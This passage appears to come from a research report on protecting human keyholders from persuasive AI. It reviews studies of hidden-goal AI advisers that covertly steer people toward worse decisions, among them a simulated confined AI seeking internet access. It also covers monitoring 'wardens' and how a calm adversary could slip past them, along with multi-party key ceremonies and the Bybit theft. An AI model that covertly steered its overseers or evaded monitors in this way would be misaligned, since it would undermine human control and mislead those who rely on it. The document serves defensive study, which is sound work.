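The 8% figure comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) and is the share of American adults who told the Pew Research Center in October that they were using chatbots for information about the elections. A 0.2-point change in support changes the margin between two parties by 0.4 points, far less than a typical polling error. The midterms therefore show that AI did not sway voters on a huge scale, but they show very little about how persuasive it is to the people who consult it.

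Tadepalli cites other evidence, including OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations gained a real audience, and many faked engagement by replying to their own posts. But the report is from 2024, and a successful covert operation would be less likely to appear in it.

### Is attention a barrier or a skill?

Most people who have compared persuasion in the laboratory with persuasion in the world agree that attention explains much of the difference. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing an established view harder still. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is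 modest even though AI makes the argument itself almost free, which suggests that most of the cost lies in reaching someone who will listen.

In an assessment published in October 2026, Linch gives more weight to AI's weak effects in the world than to its strong results in experiments. Linch is only moderately confident, and thinks people understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or hacking.

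The field experiment came out a month later and supports Simon's account more directly. The same population hardly responded to covert remarks but moved a great deal after one proper conversation, so the models did not lack the ability to argue. But Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include capturing attention and building relationships. Under that definition, a model that argues well but can't get people to talk to it is not very persuasive.

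The disagreement matters for forecasts. If attention is scarce because people have only so many hours in the day, better models will do little to change that, but if getting attention is a skill, later models may acquire it, as some companions, entertainers and preachers have. The experiment cannot settle this, because Velez and colleagues deliberately prevented the chatbot from trying to get attention.

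### How far inattention protects voters

For now, voters are hard to influence mainly because AI rarely has a chance to argue with them. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that 5% to 18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political, and that most of these were requests for facts. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that Americans asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01% of their conversations with Claude in late September.

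These habits can change within one electoral cycle. If people start asking an assistant how to vote as casually as they ask it for a recipe, reach could move from the top of the table towards the bottom without any improvement in the models. The online post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could also work through a person's allies, constituents and social media feeds, so avoiding chatbots would not be enough. Most of this is speculation about systems that do not exist yet, but voters' present safety depends on the assumption that AI can influence only the people who choose to talk to it.

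The inattention that protects voters from a persuasive AI also makes them less useful as a safeguard. Hurwicz counted on them to vote out corrupt supervisors, but voters who ignore every political message will also miss an honest warning about such an AI.

### The official who has to read

Low exposure protected the voters, but a keyholder cannot rely on inattention, because her job is to read the reports about the system. If the system can influence those reports, its arguments reach her every time, which puts her in the bottom row of the table. The 21-point figure, however, does not apply to a decision for which she is responsible.

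The closest evidence comes from a pilot that Velez and colleagues ran on the same platform. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They had secretly instructed it to stress the mental health benefits to half of the participants and give the rest a balanced account. The slanted version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert remarks on basic income. The shift was still 0.10 three weeks later, but about nine weeks after the pilot ended it was a statistically insignificant 0.03. The pilot was not preregistered and concerned a different subject, so the comparison is rough. Still, the pilot shows that covert persuasion can work when people have a reason to engage with the topic, and that some of the effect can outlast a short waiting period.

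Officials have some advantages over the participants because they know their subject, have colleagues to consult, and can demand evidence. But questioning the system may give it another chance to persuade them. MIT Sloan describes a study of employees at the consulting firm BCG in which a model argued harder for its suggestions when its work was checked, even when the suggestions were wrong. An official who checks carefully might therefore hear more of the system's arguments than a careless one.

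A member of the public who suspects a chatbot of bias can switch to another, and Velez and colleagues expect that threat to help restrain companies. But an official who suspects the monitoring system may be unable to switch, if she has no other source of information about what it monitors.

Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch covert persuasion by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and watching for changes in its answers. This should work quite well for a public chatbot, because a campaign to influence millions of people has to show up in what the chatbot tells them. Covert persuasion is harder to catch in a single report about an event that only the system observed. The auditor has no earlier answer to compare it with, and an adversary needs to slant only the one report the decision depends on.

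## Decision-makers advised by an AI with a hidden goal

An official who has to rely on an AI system's advice may be unable to tell whether the advice serves her or someone else. In the closest experiment to her situation, the preregistered study in *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave 120 online volunteers an AI adviser that sometimes had a secret goal. They counted how often people made the decision the adviser was steering them towards.

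### Four decisions

Each volunteer made four decisions, talking each one over with the adviser. They chose between two job candidates, decided which files a coding assistant could access, picked a bold or a safe strategy to present to a board, and put money into one of three simulated funds. The adviser was honest in two of the four conversations, selected at random, and in the other two it had instructions to steer the volunteer towards a worse choice.

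Some of the volunteers also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. The warden could not see the adviser's private reasoning or block its messages, and the volunteers could ignore the warnings. The adviser was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Without a warden, the disloyal adviser got its way 65.4% of the time. With one, it got its way 30.4% of the time.

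| Decision | What the disloyal adviser pushed for | Fall in its success with a warden (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | A fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 |
| File access | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 |
| Board pitch | The bold strategy, despite its worse prospects | 38 |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 (not statistically significant) |

The hiring result is hard to interpret because the groups were small. The study had about 240 conversations with a disloyal adviser, or roughly 30 for each decision with a warden and 30 without, so the 19-point fall has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. The warden may have made no difference to hiring, or it may have helped nearly as much as it did elsewhere. It could plausibly do worse on hiring because the choice is harder to check. A volunteer could calculate the expected return on each fund, and in one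 message the warden told the volunteer to stick to the calculations, but comparing two candidates takes judgement, as many official decisions do.

The 65.4% is also hard to interpret because no group made these decisions without an adviser, and some people would presumably have picked the bold strategy or the weaker candidate anyway. The comparison between volunteers with and without a warden avoids this problem because the researchers assigned wardens at random.

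In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some people took the quiz alone, while others had a partner who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when the partner was a human with a financial incentive to persuade them. Claude's misleading advice also made people less accurate than those who took the quiz alone, so a disloyal adviser can do harm even when people lose money by following its advice.

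Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues think people became less compliant once they saw that the AI was unreliable. This is only mildly reassuring, because Claude was arguing for the wrong answer about half the time. An adviser with a single hidden goal could give good advice about everything else, so the official would have good reason to trust it more each month.

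### The cost to honest advice

The warden sometimes warned people about an honest adviser. Volunteers with an honest adviser made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often on average when the warden was present. In the hiring task, the warden tended to mistake ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it encouraged some people who were already worried about the worst outcome to give up a better expected return.

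Not all of the 8.6 points represent harm. Volunteers who refused to give the honest coding assistant access to a folder often offered to upload the specific file it needed, which is arguably better. In the board pitch, the warden moved people towards the right choice even when the adviser was honest.

Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common disloyal advisers are. On these figures, it prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 conversations with a disloyal adviser and spoils 8.6 good ones in every 100 with an honest adviser. If both mistakes are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm when more than about 20% of conversations involve a disloyal adviser. For a keyholder who considers an unwarranted release nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, that threshold falls to about 2.7%. An organisation that mostly trusts its AI systems could therefore reasonably do without wardens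 for routine work and still insist on them for irreversible decisions.

### Knowing the target

In one of the two disloyal conversations, the adviser also received a profile of the volunteer, made up of their personality test scores and answers to questions about chatbots, programming and investing. The profile made no significant difference to the adviser's success in any of the four decisions. Success was 20.1 points higher with the profile in the board pitch, 18.8 points lower in hiring, and almost unchanged in the other two.

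The average of the four differences is only about one point, but its margin of error is roughly 13 points, so the study could have missed a useful advantage. Wachowiak and colleagues accept that it may have been too small to find one. They found no effect in a much larger set of simulations either, and personal information added very little in the British policy experiments. In all of these tests, the AI had only a short profile of a stranger, so the results are weak evidence about an adviser that has worked with the same official for a year.

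### Wardens weaker than the adversary

Language models also played the human decision-makers in the simulations. The 14 scenarios included a confined AI that asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access, and a researcher who presses a safety reviewer to approve a model despite three unresolved problems. In each of seven model families, the most capable model played the adversary and the least capable played the target. The researchers then varied the strength of the warden.

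| Warden | Adversary's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As weak as the target | 13.5% |
| In between | 12.8% |
| As strong as the adversary | 10.8% |

The weakest wardens gave almost nine tenths as much protection as the strongest. This is encouraging for anyone who has to oversee a system more capable than every available trusted model. It also makes sense, because the warden has the easier job. The adversary has to persuade someone without being detected, while the warden only has to detect the attempt and warn a person who is willing to listen.

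The content of the warnings seems to matter. Adversaries succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed alert. Instructing the target to be sceptical from the start also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. It is unclear how much of this applies to people, who might become more careful simply because they know a warden is there. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a short written notice offers some protection. One version said that language models can be instructed to persuade, and another added which side this AI had been instructed to argue for. An official advised by an AI with a hidden goal could receive only the first version.

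The simulations probably overstate how well wardens would protect people. The simulated targets followed warnings very closely, whereas a human official might dismiss the tenth warning of the week. Honest agents were also hurt more, with their success falling by 14.8 points. And the gaps between models in each family were much smaller than the gap between a superintelligence and anything watching it would be. Even across these modest gaps, the strongest wardens were significantly better than the weakest. Nobody knows how quickly protection would decline as the gap widened.

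A larger problem is that the test did not require the adversary to get past the warden. Its standard instructions told it to persuade the other party and did not mention that anyone was watching. It never saw the warnings, and nobody had trained it to avoid them. The warden's instructions told it to look for things like false urgency, guilt, suspicious claims and attempts to get around procedures, so a patient adversary offering calm, plausible advice would give it much less to report. The 30.4% therefore measures one adversary on one occasion, and is weak evidence of the worst that a more capable adversary could do.

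A useful follow-up would give the adversary many attempts against the same warden and let it learn from the results. If weak wardens still helped, there would be a much stronger case that a defence can work without matching the adversary's capability. This result would not establish a bound that covers every adversary, but it would show that the protection can persist after an adversary adapts.

The official also has to trust the warden. Volunteers rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, and it accidentally moved some of them away from good decisions. A disloyal warden could do the same on purpose, helped by the fact that people regard it as their protector. The adviser and the warden in the human study both came from Google, so an undiscovered flaw in the company's training might affect both. Using a warden from another developer would reduce that risk, but someone would still have to choose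 the warden, install it and check that nobody has altered it. A weak warden may be better here, because a small, well-understood model is easier to test thoroughly than one as capable as the adversary.

An adversary that succeeds 30% of the time is still far too successful against a single keyholder. Wardens would help a group more. If five people decide independently, halving each person's chance of yielding reduces the chance that all five yield from 12% to 0.3%. This advantage shrinks if the five share one warden and it misses the same thing for all of them.

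### Judges and caseworkers

A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that gave real judges, civil servants or other officials an adviser with a hidden goal. The closest studies involve honest assistants, planted mistakes or irrelevant information, and each covers only part of the problem.

The largest shows how quickly officials can come to use an AI adviser. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly gave some of 1,559 Pakistani trial judges access to JudgeGPT, an assistant built for the country's courts. Only about a quarter of the judges were already familiar with language models. Training in using the tool increased usage fourfold compared with general training on technology and law. A district with a typical share of judges who had both the tool and the training resolved about 1,848 more cases a year (6.3%), and appeals fell slightly.

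JudgeGPT had no hidden goal, so the study did not test how well judges resist an assistant that has one. But it shows the kind of evidence a court would use to decide whether to keep an assistant. That evidence would look almost the same if the assistant were disloyal in one type of case, because a slant in a few dozen judgments would barely change the number of cases resolved or the overall rate of appeals.

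Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested what happens when professionals receive bad advice. The 125 caseworkers in the study helped people apply for food assistance at nonprofits in Los Angeles and had about four years of experience on average. They answered 45 difficult questions about the rules. Those without a chatbot got 49% right. The others saw a suggested answer to every question, and the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

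A wrong suggestion from the chatbot reduced caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds on the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest. A sentence or two of confident text was enough to mislead them, even though nobody was trying to persuade them. They also rejected a lot of good advice, answering only 65% of the hardest questions correctly even with a chatbot that was always right. The caseworkers seem to have had trouble distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones, so telling them to trust the chatbot less might have lost them as many correct answers as it gained.

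Even the least accurate chatbots, with 53% to 73% of their suggestions correct, raised the caseworkers' overall accuracy by 8 points. An adviser that was right about 44 questions and deliberately wrong about the 45th would score very well on any measure of average performance.

Seniority may not protect decision-makers much either. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were influenced by how sympathetically the case materials portrayed the defendant, although this was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o and a group of students were not influenced by it. This is weak evidence because there were only 31 judges, and some judges may believe that sympathy has a proper place in justice. The result matters here because an AI that summarises a case for a judge also chooses how sympathetic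 the defendant appears.

Advice can also be slanted without anyone intending it. According to a summary published by AlgorithmWatch, changing a detail in a prompt, such as the minister's name, sometimes led a chatbot to present the opposite policy as the one best supported by evidence. An official who noticed a slant would have to work out whether it came from a hidden goal or from the wording of her prompt.

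Without a direct test, a designer can only guess how often officials would yield to a disloyal adviser, and whether they would do better or worse than the 65.4% suggests. Their expertise and colleagues may help them, but they are also busier than the volunteers and may have months of good experience with the adviser. An experiment seems feasible, since judges already take part in studies with simulated cases, where a disloyal adviser would not put any real defendant at risk.

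### Training people to resist

Organisations routinely test their employees against one kind of deception by sending them fake phishing emails. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or give away a password. These tests provide much better evidence about how well training works than anything available for AI persuasion.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent ten different fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees, and each person received about one a month. Four groups each saw a different kind of training whenever they clicked on a link, and a fifth saw only an error page. The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained one. Employees who had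 recently completed their compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had completed it long before.

The choice of email affected the click rate far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on the least effective message, about an Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about changes to the holiday policy. An attacker who found a better message could therefore gain many times the clicks that the training prevented.

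By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to click on a given email, the figure would have been about two thirds, so the clicks were spread quite widely rather than coming from a few gullible people. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth. An organisation that chose its keyholders from people with clean records after a few tests would still appoint many who would eventually fail.

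The training did so little partly because people ignored it. Over half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fall for a later email than those who left one unfinished, though this may be because conscientious people are more likely to finish. A keyholder's employer could insist on much better training, but its effect is mostly unknown and would have to be very large to make up for a much more skilful adversary.

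Warnings at the moment of decision look more promising. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at another company, found that warnings on suspicious emails worked well, while training after a mistake did not help and could even make people more vulnerable. In the same study, employees' reports of suspicious messages let the company detect new attacks quickly. The finding on warnings fits the results for wardens, which also step in while the person is deciding. Companies seem to be drawing the same conclusion. *Social Engineering Detection Moves Into the Live Conversation* (Townsend, 2026) describes a move towards AI tools that detect deception in real time.

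### A voice like the Secretary of State's

Attackers already use AI to try to deceive senior officials. In mid-June 2025, someone created an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. According to Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025), the impostor then tried to reach at least five people by text and by voicemail in an AI-generated voice, including three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress.

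An unnamed official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). It is unclear from the press reports whether the five recipients ignored the messages, checked with the State Department, or replied before becoming suspicious. The department put thousands of people on guard by sending a warning to every embassy and consulate on 3 July, and it also decided to alert foreign governments.

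The case is weak evidence that officials are hard to fool. Failed impersonations are more likely to become public than successful ones, because a victim who never discovers the deception has nothing to report. The attempts also continued after the FBI warned in May 2025 about AI-generated voice messages that impersonated senior officials and targeted other officials and their contacts. In December the FBI said the activity dated back to 2023, according to CyberScoop. Attackers would probably not have persisted for two years if the messages never worked, although the messages cost so little that an occasional success might be enough.

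An official who receives such a call has one defence that does not depend on recognising a fake. She can hang up and ring the real Secretary of State on a number she already has. This second channel protects her however good the imitation is, unless the adversary controls it too. The defence also fails if she is too busy or too embarrassed to make the call.

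## Keys split among several people: the internet's root key and the Bybit theft

A group of keyholders also needs a second way to check what they are told, like the official's call to the real Secretary of State. The organisation that runs the internet's naming system requires several people to act together to use its most important key, and there has been no publicly known misuse since 2010. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit also required several approvals for transfers, but it lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 because all the approvers relied on the same false information.

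### What the root key protects

When someone types a web address, the domain name system (DNS) finds the numerical address of the right computer. The original system had no strong protection against forged answers, so an attacker who tampered with a reply could send a bank's customers to a fake site. A set of extensions called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, which let the computers that look up addresses detect forgeries. Signatures at each level of the system confirm the keys of the level below. Those at the root confirm the keys for .org, for example, and those at .org confirm the keys for names that end in .org. There is no level above the root to confirm its key, so the computers that check signatures store the root's public key in advance.

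The root has two kinds of key. Verisign, an American company, uses a working key to sign the root's list of top-level domains every day. The root key signing key, or root key, signs only the working keys. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, manages the root key through its Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) function. Anyone who could secretly use the root key could sign a false working key and then forge answers for any domain. They would still have to deliver those answers to their victims, and many websites have other protection, so this would fall well short of control of the internet.

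### Three of seven and five of seven

ICANN keeps the private half of the key in hardware security modules at two American sites, one on each coast. The modules are tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a module can destroy the key if it detects tampering.

Each site has seven "crypto officers", and any three of them can activate a module there. Another seven people, who serve both sites, hold shares of a recovery key, and any five can unlock the encrypted backups if the modules fail. Requiring only three officers suits a job done four times a year, because it can go ahead even if four are ill or delayed. Recovery should almost never be needed, so requiring five people causes little inconvenience.

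These 21 people, called the trusted community representatives, come from the wider community of internet engineers. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or Verisign may serve. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists their names, roles and countries. The representatives are from 17 countries, and four have served since 2010. Outsiders can use the published list to scrutinise the keyholders, but an adversary can also use it to learn whom to approach.

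The representatives are only some of the people involved. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) describes a series of barriers, each requiring different people.

| Action | People required |
|---|---|
| Enter the safe room | A ceremony administrator and an internal witness |
| Reach the modules and the officers' credentials | Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs |
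| Activate a module | Three of the site's seven officers |
| Restore the key from a backup | Five of the seven recovery holders, plus an administrator, a witness and a safe controller to reach the encrypted copy |

Activating a module therefore takes at least seven people in four roles. IANA states that the chance of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. This is easy to check for a ceremony with one particular administrator and one particular witness. The chance that at least one controller in a pair is dishonest is 0.0975, and the chance that at least three of seven officers are is about 0.0038. The chance of a full set is

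0.05 × 0.05 × 0.0975² × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000009,

or about one in 11 million.

The claim holds if 5% is the right figure and each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. If an adversary could win over each person with probability 0.5, the chance of getting a full set would be 11%, and at 0.9 it would be 79%. The formula also counts people as dishonest only if they know they are doing something wrong. An officer who inserts her credential because someone has tricked her into believing the procedure is in order still counts as honest.

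### The order of a ceremony

ICANN calls each use of the root key a key signing ceremony. The steps below come from the practice statement, an older edition of it (IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator*, 2020), and CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file containing the public keys that will need signatures in the next quarter, and sends it to IANA.
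2. On the day, the administrator and the witness open the safe room, and the controllers open the safes. Each officer then uses a physical key to open a deposit box holding her credential in a tamper-evident bag.
3. IANA confirms the file's hash with Verisign by telephone or some other separate route. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes it.
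4. Staff carry the file on removable media to a signing computer that has no network connection.
5. Three officers insert their credentials one at a time, and the module signs nine sets of keys, each for use during a ten-day period.
6. Staff return the signed file to Verisign, which checks the signatures against the root's published public key.

The participants follow a script while external auditors and other witnesses watch. ICANN broadcasts the ceremony live and keeps the recording. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) has the archived broadcast, the agenda and links to formal audit footage for one held in February 2025. Staff examine the logs after every ceremony and keep them for at least ten years.

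A script leaves little room for persuasion. No officer has to decide whether signing the keys is a good idea, and an officer who proposed skipping a step would do so in front of witnesses and cameras. Deception is a more serious risk, because nobody in the room can see the calculations inside the module. The officers all rely on the same signing computer and software, so if the software displayed the correct file but signed a different one, inserting more credentials would not help.

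The operator has tried to protect this shared source of information. Outside reviewers examine the critical parts of the signing software, and staff check that the hash of the installed version matches the expected one. Verisign's final check would catch a wrong signature in the returned file, but not an extra signature smuggled out separately. These checks involve people and computers outside the ceremony room, so an adversary would have to defeat several of them. Some of the protection still depends on the reviewers having understood the code.

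### When the officers could not travel

A ceremony needs only three of the seven representatives, but in early 2020 the pandemic threatened to keep almost all of them away. ICANN had deliberately chosen people from around the world, and its *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* acknowledged that this distribution, which normally reduces risk, was now causing the problem. This common-cause failure threatened to block a legitimate action rather than allow a forbidden one. The April ceremony had to produce the signatures for the quarter starting in July, and Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*, reported the board's warning about what might happen without them.

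In late March, Kim Davies of IANA emailed the options to the technical community. Kisteleki (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, quotes three: go ahead as planned, reschedule with only US-based representatives, or hold a ceremony with staff alone under the disaster recovery procedure. Staff could get the absent officers' credentials by opening the deposit boxes with keys the officers sent them, or by drilling the boxes open.

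Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. The operator argued instead, in another message in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, that trust should come from several overlapping mechanisms and not depend critically on the representatives.

With the approval of its board, ICANN held the ceremony without representatives in the building. It moved the ceremony to its west coast site in El Segundo, California. According to ICANN's *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (2020), ICANN worked with four representatives to transfer their credentials securely. A different ICANN employee in the Los Angeles area looked after each representative's items. On 23 April, seven people carried out the ceremony while the representatives and others took part remotely. They signed keys to cover nine months instead of the usual three,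 so that nobody would have to travel again that year.

This was probably the right decision. The emergency was real, ICANN debated its plans in public, and anyone could watch the result. But ICANN recruits officers from outside so that its own staff cannot use the key by themselves, and the decision removed that protection. Once employees had the officers' items, an officer who objected could complain on the video link but could no longer withhold her credential.

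The drilling option suggests that this protection was always weaker than the threshold implied. The module requires three credentials, but all seven are in a safe inside ICANN's building. Staff could take an officer's credential without her physical key, though it would be hard to do so unnoticed.

The 2020 and 2025 editions of the practice statement both allow exceptions to the procedural and technical controls after the operator declares a disaster. Exceptions must go no further than necessary, and management must approve, document and disclose them. An adversary might therefore do better to wait for an emergency, or fake one, than to corrupt an ordinary ceremony. People could no longer rely on the script for every decision and would have to judge which protections they could safely relax, so arguments would matter much more. Exceptions can also last, and ICANN did not return to face-to-face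 ceremonies until 2022, according to slides published by NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group.

The rules can change without an emergency too. In 2020 the practice statement required modules certified at level 4 of an American government security standard. The 2025 edition accepts level 3, and temporarily allows modules still awaiting certification if no suitable certified ones exist. The reason may well be mundane, since the old modules had reached the end of their life. But even the quality of the hardware depends on a committee of representatives from ICANN and its affiliate. They control the document, and they alone decide which amendments are important enough to require public notice.

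### Replacing the key in October 2026

The pandemic also delayed the replacement of the root key. ICANN had intended to change it every three years, but the key it began using in October 2018 stayed in service for eight years. Staff generated a successor in 2023, abandoned it because the hardware was being retired, and generated another in 2024.

A new root key is useless until computers around the world trust it. In the main automatic method, the operator publishes the new key in the root's records and signs it with the old one, and a computer that sees this for 30 days starts to trust the new key. ICANN published the new key in January 2025, 21 months before using it. Before the change, it reported that more than 95% of the computers sending it data had adopted the new key.

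The new key took over on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of problems on some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. The operator plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root's records on 22 March, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

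The waiting period is itself a useful safeguard. If someone used the old key to introduce a fraudulent successor, the fraudulent key would be publicly visible for a month before computers that update automatically began to trust it. Thousands of engineers who had never attended a ceremony could notice it and warn others. But this works only if some of them are looking, and it would do little against a forged answer sent to just one victim.

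### Several signers and one website

Bybit's signers had no such waiting period. The exchange kept much of its customers' ether, a major cryptocurrency, in a "cold wallet", whose keys are kept off the internet. A program on the Ethereum network controlled the wallet and moved money only if several authorised people signed the instruction.

On 21 February 2025, Bybit staff prepared what seemed to be a routine transfer to a wallet the exchange used for daily business. The signers, including chief executive Ben Zhou, saw the expected transfer on their screens and approved it. They had actually signed an instruction to replace the program that controlled the sending wallet. The new program let the thieves empty that wallet without any further signatures.

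Five days later the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, specifically to hacking activity it calls TraderTraitor. Bybit published investigations by two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, that traced the attack to Safe, which supplied the website the signers used to view and approve transfers. Safe confirmed that the attackers had compromised the computer of one of its developers.

The investigators found that the attackers had changed the code that Safe's website sent to its users. The altered code targeted Bybit's wallet, so other customers were unlikely to notice anything wrong. The attackers restored the clean version within minutes of the theft. Sygnia's initial investigation found no sign that they had broken into Bybit's own systems.

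Each signer also had to confirm the instruction on a small hardware device. The device should have given them a second view of the transaction, but it displayed technical data that was hard to interpret. The signers in effect relied on the website to know what they were approving.

As far as the investigations show, no signer was disloyal or was talked into helping. The wallet required several approvals. The attackers, who were people of ordinary human intelligence, got all of them by compromising one developer at another company, who had no authority to approve anything. The same website misled all the signers, so it was a common cause of failure, like the false document in the calculation about multi-party authorisation.

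Splitting a key works well against theft by one person, which is the main danger it is meant to prevent. If a single Bybit signer had tried to send the funds to a private account, the others could have seen the wrong destination and refused to sign. But this works only if they can see the real destination.

### What an independent check would have required

To catch the substitution, a signer needed to know the correct instruction without relying on Safe's website. The person requesting the transfer could have supplied the amount, destination and type of operation by telephone or through another system. The signer could then have entered those details into separate software on a separate computer, calculated the hash, and compared it with the one on the hardware device. The two would have differed, because an instruction to replace the wallet's program produces a different hash from an ordinary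 transfer.

This is roughly what IANA does when it confirms Verisign's file through a second route. The check is tedious, and people who do it every week and never find anything wrong will be tempted to skip it. Even an unreliable check would make extra signers useful again, though, if each signer did it separately, using their own evidence. If each of three signers checks properly half the time, the chance that none of them does is one in eight. With six signers, it is one in 64.

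A signer who finds a mismatch also has to tell the others. If she only declines to sign, and the wallet has more signers than it needs, the attackers may get the missing approval from someone less careful. The signers should also not all use the same checking software, because its supplier would then be in the position that Safe was in.

The two systems differ in other ways that affect how easily someone could catch a deception.

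| | Root key ceremony | Bybit transfer |
|---|---|---|
| What the signers approve | A similar set of keys every quarter | A new instruction each time |
| Second source of information | Verisign confirms the file's hash separately | A hardware device whose display was hard to interpret |
| Who else is watching | Auditors, witnesses and the public | Mainly the signers and Bybit's staff |
| Time before the approval takes effect | At least 33 days for an ordinary ceremony | Almost none |
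| Remedy after a failure | An emergency replacement key within 48 hours, though computers elsewhere must then adopt it | No way to recall the transfer, only to trace the money and ask others to freeze it |

The delay may matter as much as the hash. A one-day wait before any change to the wallet's program took effect would have given Bybit a chance to discover that it had approved one. But a delay is a problem for an exchange, whose customers expect to withdraw their money quickly, in a way that it isn't for a ceremony held on a fixed schedule.

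### A record without a test

The ceremony's record is limited evidence that people can protect a key. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists the one planned for April 2026 as the 61st. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, even 61 clean ceremonies would be compatible with a failure rate of about 5% per ceremony. That estimate is generous to the ceremony because the rule should count attacks, and there is no public record of anyone seriously trying to corrupt the officers.

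Nobody has tested the ceremony against a superhuman persuader, so its record does not prove any limit on such an adversary's chance of success. The record shows that the procedure copes with ordinary absence, equipment changes and a pandemic, and presumably that it deters casual dishonesty. An adversary might also bypass the people altogether. According to the 2020 practice statement, the root key is a 2,048-bit RSA key, so anyone who could factor a number of that size could calculate the private key without access to the safes.

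The ceremony would also be hard to copy for decisions about AI. The officers never have to hear from an adversary, and everyone knows in advance roughly what the right file looks like. A keyholder deciding whether to release an AI system has no correct answer to compare with the one in front of her. She could use a hash to check that nobody had altered the safety report since it was finished, which would stop the trick that worked on Bybit, but she couldn't use it to check whether the system had misled the people who wrote the report.

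## Choosing who holds the post: the XZ Utils backdoor and Venice's lotteries

The root key's officers have a script to follow, and Bybit's signers mainly lacked a reliable view of what they were signing. Scripts and independent checks help people who want to do the job properly. An adversary that relies on selection influences who gets the job instead of changing anyone's mind, so it may be able to avoid such people. A warden cannot help an official who welcomes bad advice, and neither can a second channel that the official has no intention of using.

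### The odds of finding someone compliant

Suppose that 2% of the qualified candidates for a keyholder's post would do what an adversary wants, perhaps because they share its aims or dislike saying no. An organisation that draws a name at random runs a 2% risk. An adversary that is free to choose among 200 candidates needs only one who would comply, and the chance that there is at least one is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98.

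The risk has gone from 2% to 98%, although the average candidate is exactly as trustworthy as before.

| Candidates the adversary can choose among | Chance that at least one would comply | Chance that at least five would comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 |
| 10 | 18% | Under 0.001% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 98% | 37% |
| 500 | Over 99.99% | 97% |

The last column applies to a safeguard that needs five people to agree. If the organisation draws all five at random, the chance that all of them would comply is 0.02^5, or about one in 300 million. If the adversary fills the posts from 200 candidates, the chance is 37%. Multi-party authorisation therefore gives much less protection when one party influences all the appointments, which is another kind of common-cause failure.

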